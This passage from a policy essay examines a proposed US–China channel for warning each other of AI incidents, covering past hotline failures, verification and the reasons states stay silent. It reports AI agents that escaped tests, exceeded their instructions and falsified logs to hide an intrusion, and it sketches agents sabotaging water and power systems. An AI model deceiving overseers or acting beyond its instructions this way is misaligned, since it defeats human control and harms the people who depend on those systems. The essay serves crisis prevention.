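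Most of the gaps in the table would make a warning slower or less clear, but only a missing address would stop it, because a government can't send a warning until it knows which office will answer. Without an agreed threshold or form, it can still send a rough warning in plain sentences. The two governments could therefore make the channel minimally usable within days by exchanging the names and numbers of two duty desks and testing the connection, while negotiators worked on the definitions.

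### Earlier lines between Washington and Beijing

American officials have had trouble reaching Chinese leaders over existing lines during crises, which is a reason to test a new line early. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, but the two did not speak until a week after the bombing. On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days. American officials again had trouble reaching anyone senior in Beijing.

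The equipment was not at fault in either case. A common explanation is that Chinese officials would not talk to Washington before their leaders had agreed on a position. That would be a serious problem for any line that depends on conversation. It matters less for a written notification, which a watch officer can receive and pass to network defenders without taking a position. If the United States had sent China a technical notice in 2001, someone could at least have read it that night.

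The Defense Telephone Link has the same weakness as the leaders' hotline. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defense ministers, and China declined. Even with a willing partner, the 48 hours' notice the link requires would make it nearly useless for AI incidents. The attack on Hugging Face peaked and ended within about three days, so an official who asked for a call at the start would have got through when most of the damage was done.

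The cyber agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi reached in September 2015 is a less familiar precedent but closer to AI. They agreed that each country should respond promptly when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and they promised a hotline for problems with those requests. In 2017, under Trump, the two governments replaced the accompanying dialogue with a new one, which met once and lapsed. There is little public evidence that the hotline did much. Like the 2026 channel, it depended on a political dialogue to keep it going.

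The talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 have lasted better. China canceled a meeting in 2022, but the talks resumed in 2024. Officers from both countries met again in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, 2026, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. They reviewed how each side had followed agreed rules for encounters over the past year and set the agenda for the next working group, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026).

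These talks are more useful for reviewing an accident afterward than for responding to one as it happens. The agreement was three years old when the planes collided in 2001, but it didn't get anyone to answer the telephone. That September, the two sides used it to hold a special meeting on how to avoid another collision.

### China's launch notices to Russia

China can also run a routine exchange of warnings. In 2009 it signed an agreement with Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, and in 2020 they extended it for ten years. They had to agree on which launches to report and what to include, and their officials had to learn how to send and receive the notices. China also files yearly declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so its ministries are used to collecting facts and reporting them abroad on a schedule.

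China's launch notification agreement with Russia is better evidence that China can give warnings than that it is willing to. Russia is a friendly neighbor, and announcing a planned launch embarrasses nobody. Neither government publishes the notices, so outsiders can't tell how complete or punctual they are. China has kept its launch notices to the United States voluntary. To give an AI warning, Beijing would have to tell a rival about an accident, which the agreement with Russia has never required.

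But the agreement weakens the argument that the Chinese system is too centralized for preauthorized messages. Beijing has accepted a standing duty to notify another nuclear power of launches, and has kept to the arrangement for 17 years without public complaint from Moscow. American negotiators could cite this record and ask China to treat a basic AI alert as it treats a launch notice to Russia.

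### Talks led by trade officials

Bessent and He Lifeng are economic officials, and China has formally placed the AI talks under their authority. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). United Daily News reports that officials were preparing the November round in the same framework.

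Diplomats and security officials had led the 2024 talks. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs. China's foreign ministry led its side, with support from the ministries for science and industry, the planning commission and the cyberspace regulator. The newsletter adds that Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to support better relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as specialized work on security risks. If Beijing still thinks this way, it may care more about holding the dialogue than about keeping the channel staffed at night.

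The trade track has the advantage that Bessent and He meet often and can take questions straight to their presidents. That is probably why the channel went from proposal to agreement in less than a week. The officials in the 2024 talks had no comparable schedule, and their talks stopped after one meeting.

The drawback is that AI safety is now discussed in the same talks as tariffs and chips. The trade truce was due to expire on November 10, and the two countries extended it by only two months, so another deadline falls in January. On November 16 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent defended those limits in the interview where he announced the understanding on military AI, and he called some Chinese models "dangerous". A Chinese official who received an AI warning from Bessent's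 department might reasonably wonder whether it was also meant to influence the trade talks.

So far the dispute over chips has not stopped the talks on AI. The leaders met three days after the new restrictions, and Xi still asked for more communication on AI risks. But no one knows how well the channel would work if the truce collapsed. The safest plan would be to let the trade officials finish the agreement and then have offices that don't handle tariffs run the channel day to day. Bessent and He could still step in if one side stopped answering.

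### Who would answer in Beijing

China's foreign ministry is the natural counterpart of the State Department. It led the 2024 talks, has English speakers and knows how to handle an awkward message from Washington. But it is far removed from the networks under attack, so a warning could get lost in the ministry, as the Norwegian rocket notice did in Moscow.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, deals more directly with such incidents. It already receives reports of serious cyber incidents through provincial offices, so it could compare an American warning with recent reports from Chinese hospitals or power companies. It also has power over Chinese developers, and it has a direct connection to the Communist Party's leadership because it doubles as the office of a Party commission. But it has much less practice dealing with foreign governments. Its staff would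 also have to judge what an American notice implied about Chinese companies they regulate, and some might see their job as protecting those companies.

CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, already exchanges technical reports with similar teams abroad and could quickly check a list of network addresses. The technical attachment could sensibly go there, though CNCERT can't speak for the government. Paul Triolo told VOA that dedicated technical staff could work within existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

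China could divide the work much as Elmgren and Koh propose for Washington, with a foreign ministry official in charge and a deputy from the regulator.

Negotiators should also separate acknowledging a warning from replying to it, so that the receiving government can take a day or longer to decide on a reply. An officer who needs permission to reply may be able to acknowledge a warning without it if superiors have approved acknowledgments in advance.

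### Competing designs

The channel that Trump and Xi announced looks most like the one Elmgren and Koh proposed after the Beijing summit. Their proposed channel would be voluntary, run by civilians and used only for grave incidents. It is appealing because neither country would have to reveal how its models work or accept limits on them, and neither legislature would have to vote.

Godek and Elmgren later gave priority to the standing dialogue and treated notification as one part of it. Their reasoning fits the record of 1999 and 2001, when a working line did not help because the people at one end were not ready to use it. Specialists are more likely to understand a hurried message if they have already discussed what "contained" means and worked through an old case together. Kelly and colleagues make a similar point in their title, that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before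 the first AI crisis.

Ruhl is more concerned with the moment when an AI failure could lead to fighting. The two governments could follow his approach by setting up a new AI hotline or by adding AI to the subjects covered by their existing lines. Using the existing lines would be the cheapest choice, but the governments would need to waive the 48-hour rule for AI incidents and put a specialist on call at each end.

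Suppose an agent from an American company starts shutting down pumps in a Chinese city's water system at two in the morning, Washington time. A notification channel would be the fastest way to get the agent's network addresses to Chinese engineers. If the two countries had only a dialogue, the American specialists would know what to tell their Chinese colleagues but might not have a secure way to reach them until morning. And if Chinese leaders took the failure for an attack and began to prepare a response, Trump would have to call Xi, whatever the specialists had arranged.

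The September agreement includes both a dialogue and a channel, so the disagreement is about which to build first. Those who want the dialogue first can point to the hotline's unanswered calls. But dialogues are easy to suspend, as China showed in 2022, and participants can spend years on definitions while incidents keep happening. Starting with a basic line and a short agreed form seems better. Participants in the dialogue could then review each test call and real message, which would give them something more concrete to discuss than risk in general.

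California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed an alternative in comments to Yuyuan Tantian. He expects federal cooperation to be slow and thinks California could go first, building trust and procedures that others might copy. The state is home to most of the leading American developers and already collects reports of some incidents. It could usefully compare safety practices with Chinese officials, but the Chinese government could not learn from a state's warning what the American military or the president intended.

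### Countries outside the channel

Australia's experience shows the main limit of a channel between two governments, which is that it does not serve other countries. Even a perfect channel between Washington and Beijing would have carried nothing about the Medicare breach, because China was not involved. Many other governments have no agreed way to ask Washington about an intrusion by an American company's AI agent, let alone to ask Beijing about an intrusion by a Chinese company's agent.

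Separate lines between every pair of countries would soon become unmanageable. Connecting *n* countries this way takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 lines, which is 10 for the five nuclear powers in Gottemoeller and Zhukov's proposed network, 190 for 20 countries, and 1,596 for the 57 states of the OSCE. On a shared network, each country needs only one connection. Most OSCE states already exchange their military notices this way, each through its own national office.

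On a shared network, the sender could address a technical warning only to the states at risk, and a sensitive one to a single government. Even so, a government will worry more about leaks when dozens of others use the system. Triolo told VOA that the durability of an American–Chinese channel would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Every added member makes that information harder to protect.

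An international body could do more than a network. The IAEA and the WHO pass warnings to their members and can question a government that has stayed silent, as the WHO did over the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. A small country whose hospital had suffered an unexplained intrusion would have more success asking through such a body than writing directly to Beijing or Washington.

China prefers the United Nations, and Yuyuan Tantian calls for more countries to have a say. But VOA reports that Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Sharing warnings is not regulation, but his officials may not want to explain the difference to him. The existing network of government AI safety institutes, founded in 2024, includes the United States and Australia but not China. It was also set up for research and testing rather than urgent warnings.

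A modest alternative would be for Washington and Beijing to publish the form they use for warnings, so that other countries could adopt it for their own lines and later join them together. The two governments could also promise to tell victims elsewhere:

> A government that notifies the other of an AI incident shall at the same time warn any other state whose networks the incident may have affected.

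This clause would have helped Australia only if the breach had also been serious enough to report to China. A broader version could cover any incident abroad that a government learns about from its own companies.

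## Why a state might not send a warning, or not believe one

A government that has agreed to warn another about AI incidents must still be willing to send warnings that embarrass it, and the other government must decide whether to believe them. Nuclear notifications between the United States and Russia raised less doubt because each side could check many of them.

### How the two sides checked nuclear notifications

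If the United States told Russia under New START that it had moved a bomber from North Dakota to Louisiana, Russian satellites might photograph the aircraft at its new base. Russia could also carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and inspectors could compare the unique identification number on each bomber or missile with the notifications. Launch notices are even easier to check, because satellites can detect the heat of a rocket engine and show within minutes whether a missile left from the announced area.

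Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the growing exchange also gave both sides confidence that the information was authentic. Frequent lies would eventually have contradicted a satellite image or an inspector's report. But years of honest notices about bombers are weak evidence that a message sent in a crisis is true, because a government planning one important lie has good reason to be truthful until then.

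Ad hoc messages have never had such checks. According to Ruhl, American officials learned in 2020 that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States was going to attack. China had no way to verify that promise, yet Ruhl counts the call among those that seem to have reduced tension. It probably helped that China could see for itself whether American forces were preparing for war.

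### What could check an AI warning

Satellites cannot photograph an AI agent leaving its test environment, so the state receiving a warning would have to reconstruct the event from records, many of which belong to companies in the sending state.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the affected computers | The victim | When the agent arrived and what it did | Who started it, and whether it altered the logs |
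| Network traffic to the company running the model | Cloud and network providers | Whether the agent is still using that company's servers | Almost everything, if the agent runs on its own copy of a model |
| The developer's records | The developer | The agent's instructions, and when operators cut it off | Whether the developer has handed over everything |
| Tests by independent evaluators | The evaluators, if the developer gives them access | Whether the model behaves the same way again | Whether someone wanted it to happen this time |

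Network traffic may be the most promising evidence from outside the developer. An agent that uses a hosted model has to contact a cloud provider for every step of its reasoning, and only a few providers run the most capable models. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting loss of control and rated this traffic highly as a sign of it. But they found that companies keep many of the most revealing traces private, and that public sources alone are not enough to detect loss of control quickly or with much confidence.

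The victim's logs may be unreliable as well. According to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Investigators would need a second copy of the logs on a machine the agents had never reached.

Even excellent forensic evidence may show only whose system acted. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), a proposal on attribution and oversight, distinguishes this from who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment. The records that would answer those two questions are usually inside the country under suspicion. Knowing which country a model comes from does not answer them. Csernatoni and Pawlak note that in 2025 China-linked groups used Claude, an American company's model, against foreign governments and critical infrastructure.

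### Why a truthful government may refuse to open its records

The sender could support its account by letting the recipient examine the developer's records. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state might refuse such openness even when it is not cheating. An arms control agreement needs enough monitoring to make cheating too risky. But inspectors may also learn where a base is vulnerable, which would help their government in a war. If adequate monitoring reveals too much, the two sides cannot make a deal that would otherwise benefit both.

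Their model expresses the need for monitoring as an inequality. In a simplified form that ignores discounting of the future, an agreement can deter cheating if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by keeping the agreement, *G* is the cheater's gain from success compared with getting caught, and *k* is the cost of the effort. The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

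For illustration, suppose λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1. Monitoring must then detect cheating at least 62.5 percent of the time. If any detection rate above 50 percent would dangerously expose the inspected state, no level of monitoring works for both sides.

A rival can misread a state's refusal to be inspected, as the United States did with Iraq in the 1990s. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how his guards protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

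An AI warning does not limit weapons, so the inequality does not apply directly, but the conflict between openness and security still applies. A log of an agent ignoring its instructions may also reveal what an unreleased model can do and how its developer guards it. If the United States withheld that log from China, Chinese officials might conclude that the reported accident was an attack.

Arms control negotiators have found ways to verify claims without exposing secrets. For the INF Treaty, the United States devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. An AI developer could similarly use a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. With the first notice, it could send a hash of each hour's log but keep the logs private. If the recipient later asked about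 one hour, the developer could share that hour's log, and the recipient could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since the notice. The hash would not prove that the log was originally accurate.

Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third-party monitor that reports only whether a state has complied. An evaluator with access to the developer's records could likewise tell the other government only the time the agent exceeded its instructions and whether operators had stopped it. Beijing might not trust an American evaluator, so the two governments would have to agree on an evaluator before an incident.

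### The sender's reasons for silence

States have failed to report nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks despite a duty to do so, and they have additional reasons to delay reporting an AI incident. One is that a warning may reveal a capability. If an agent running on an American model entered a power company's control system, a warning would show a rival that the model could do that, and perhaps that its developer could not control it. A state may be as reluctant to reveal a weakness as a strength. Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections partly because they would have shown France how few supplies the British military had.

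Elmgren and Koh would limit notices to factual, technical information and keep attribution off the channel. That protects the sender's secrets reasonably well, especially when the victim has already seen what the agent can do. But the recipient most wants to know whose agent it is and whether anyone ordered the intrusion, and answering either question involves attribution. A workable rule would let a government state what it knows about its own country's systems but not speculate about anyone else's.

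A warning may also reveal an unpatched flaw. If the United States warns China, the engineers who repair the Chinese network may work for the same government as hackers who want to use that flaw against American companies. The usual remedy is protected handling, in which the recipient promises to share technical details only with network defenders. The sender cannot check whether the recipient keeps that promise, so it is safer to withhold the details until a fix is available, unless the recipient needs them to stop the damage.

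Lawyers may object that a notice admits responsibility. International law normally holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do, and *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* treats a military unit's decision to deploy an autonomous system as enough to trigger that responsibility. A private company's agent is a different matter. But a notice also proves that the government knew about the problem. A UN expert report of 2021 expects a state that knows of wrongful cyber acts from its territory to take reasonable steps against them, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *GGE報告書の主要なポイント（速報版）*. Governments could add a clause such as this:

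> A notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, and neither government shall use it as evidence of such responsibility.

The clause would remove one excuse for delay. A hospital could still use its own logs as evidence to sue the developer, and it should be able to, since the patients may deserve compensation. The clause would also do little about public anger, which probably worries political leaders more than a court case does.

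Companies have more to fear from lawsuits. A contributor to the AI Incident Database writes that after eight years companies still do not share incidents as its founders had hoped, and links this to liability for the harm recorded. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a representative of the Future Society, a policy group, argues instead that a company that reports incidents and learns from them has evidence that it acted responsibly. That should help a company that reported promptly and fixed the problem, but it should help much less if the report shows that the company ignored earlier warnings.

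A developer that reports an incident may also lose customers or a planned product launch. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* recommends voluntary, confidential reports without penalties. Confidentiality can keep the company's name out of the news for a while, but part of the 2016 cyber message to Moscow reached reporters within weeks. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, expects voluntary sharing between AI companies and the US government to fall short as companies have more to lose from transparency. If the law requires a company to report to its own government, that government can still leave the company's name out of the first notice to the other state.

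Finally, a state may worry that a rival will profit from its warning. China could demand concessions in return for taking part in the channel, or use an accident to argue that American companies should not sell AI abroad. Elmgren and Koh think such bargaining is less likely if both governments see similar risks and benefits. But the country with more advanced models may have more serious accidents to report and more secrets to protect. The bilateral reporting proposal would add to the problem, because developers from both countries would review the reports together and regularly see their competitors' failures. It would be safer to have a small group of government specialists review the reports.

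### The recipient's reasons for doubt

A government that attacked on purpose could also send a "rogue AI" notice. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that states could place independent AI attackers around the world with little to link them to their makers. Attackers might also take over someone else's agent, so even a sincere American notice could be wrong if a third country had hijacked the agent.

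Habits of military planning add to this suspicion. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on future defense planning, describes a blind spot in planning that assumes human adversaries. An officer trained that way will look for the person behind an intrusion, and may not be satisfied when told there isn't one.

At talks with the United States in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a press report that cites four people who attended. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says recognition of extreme risks is no longer one-sided, citing Shanghai AI Lab's tests for them. But a laboratory's researchers may take an accident seriously long before the generals do.

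A false notice could also be a distraction. A government might warn China of a fake attack on hospital networks so that Chinese technicians search there while its own hackers break into a port's network. The receiving state can guard against this by treating the notice as a lead and monitoring its other networks as usual. Checking a short list of addresses takes little effort, but a state should require stronger evidence before it agrees to shut down a major network.

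A forged notice might do more harm. If China received a fake American message saying that a drone swarm near Taiwan was out of control, its forces might shoot at drones that were working normally. An authenticated line makes forgery much harder, and the recipient can call back over a separate line to confirm any message that might lead to the use of force. But neither step can show that a company misled the sending government, or that the AI agent falsified the logs the notice was based on.

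### A notice after a blackout

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or worsen a war. One possible scenario is that an American company is testing an agent when it reaches the control network of a Chinese province's power grid. The agent begins disconnecting substations at 8 p.m. Beijing time. The developer notices at 8:20 and cuts off the agent's access to its model at 8:40. At 8:55 the United States sends a notice with those times, the network addresses the agent used, and a statement that nobody appears to have ordered the intrusion and that copies of the agent may still be running. This response is very fast, and it assumes that the developer was watching and that officials had approved the alert in advance.

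Chinese officials would have reason to distrust a US warning. The OECD's *China Raises Concerns Over US Plans for AI-Powered Cyber Operations* (2026), a machine-written news summary, describes Beijing's concern at reports that the Pentagon was exploring AI tools for possible attacks on Chinese infrastructure.

Suppose officials in a state that has had a blackout think an American attack and an accident are equally likely, and that the United States would send a notice calling the blackout an accident after 80 percent of accidents and 20 percent of attacks. Out of 100 such blackouts, 50 would be accidents and 50 would be attacks, so the United States would send 40 true notices and 10 false ones. Receiving a notice would therefore lower the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 percent. If the United States were as likely to send a notice after an attack as after an accident, the chance would stay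 at 50 percent.

Under the same assumptions, the absence of a notice through the channel would raise the estimated chance of an attack to 80 percent. If mistaken retaliation would be three times as harmful as waiting through the first hours of a real attack, retaliation makes sense only when that chance is above 75 percent. The Chinese government should therefore wait if it receives the notice or if no channel exists. But if the channel exists and no notice arrives, retaliation would make sense under these figures.

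That result is dangerous because a government often does not know about an accident within an hour. If it could send a prompt notice after only 10 percent of accidents and 2 percent of attacks, silence would raise the chance of an attack only from about 50 percent to about 52 percent. When governments set up the channel, they should tell each other that early silence means very little.

The details in the notice give China something better than an estimate.

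| Decision in China | No message | A message whose details match | A message whose details do not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Isolate large sections until engineers understand the problem | Block the listed addresses and restore power in stages | Isolate large sections and look for another source |
| Other networks | Search widely | Search for the listed addresses first and keep the normal watch | Search widely and treat the notice as a possible distraction |
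| Armed forces | Take defensive precautions and watch for American military movements | Avoid a visible alert and watch for American military movements | Take defensive precautions and demand an explanation |
| Retaliation | Wait for evidence of who was responsible | Wait for the developer's records | Wait for evidence beyond the false notice |

If the commands to the substations stop at 8:40 and blocking the addresses prevents new ones, China has some reason to trust the notice, because a government that wanted the blackout to continue would not help end it. But a government that needed only 40 minutes of darkness could send the same accurate details after finishing its attack. Accurate details show that the sender wants the disruption to stop now, but they are weaker evidence about how it began. China would learn more by watching whether American forces were preparing to exploit the blackout.

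### Practice before an emergency

Routine messages keep the staff in practice. If they included small incidents that China can check, they could also help China judge whether American reports are usually accurate. A good record would make a careless or routine lie less likely, though it could not rule out a planned deception in a crisis.

Joint exercises could address failures that don't show up in message counts. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that the United States and Russia use crisis communication exercises to show other nuclear powers how a warning moves through a government. Washington and Beijing could rehearse the blackout with invented network addresses and include one false detail to see whether anyone notices. The rehearsal could also measure how long a Chinese duty officer needs to get permission to reply, which would be useful to know given the unanswered calls of 1999 and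 2001.

An exercise cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack. It may also teach a dishonest government which details the other side finds convincing, so each side should keep some of its checks secret. Godek and Elmgren also propose reviews after real incidents, which would let both sides compare an early notice with what investigators later established.

### Whether a channel would replace prevention

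Some critics may worry that a channel lets governments appear to act on AI while avoiding limits on dangerous systems. The political appeal of channels gives this worry some support. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favors crisis management channels and other talks with Beijing, and notes that none of these goals "would constrain American AI development". It also warns against letting the talks drift toward enforceable limits. This lack of constraint is a problem for anyone who thinks companies should stop building certain systems until they can control them.

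China made a similar argument about nuclear risks in a 2023 paper, which said that preventing crises should come before controlling them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov reply that routine notifications are a form of prevention, because they stop misunderstandings from becoming crises. This is a fair answer for missile launches, but a warning about an AI accident comes too late to prevent the accident, though it may prevent a war over it.

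Ruhl defends a hotline as one layer of defense, to use when prevention fails. Nuclear history suggests that governments can prepare for accidents and negotiate limits at the same time. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came months before the first American–Soviet limits on strategic weapons, and the agreement to create the centers came three months before the INF Treaty. But both governments wanted limits then, whereas Trump has promised to oppose anything that would "control or stifle" AI. Canceling the channel would not change his mind and would leave both countries less prepared for an accident.

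The two governments could still use the channel to help prevent incidents. After each serious incident, the sender could report what would have stopped it, such as a stronger barrier around the test or a check before the developer gave the agent internet access. Regulators in both countries could then require their own developers to adopt that safeguard without waiting for a treaty.
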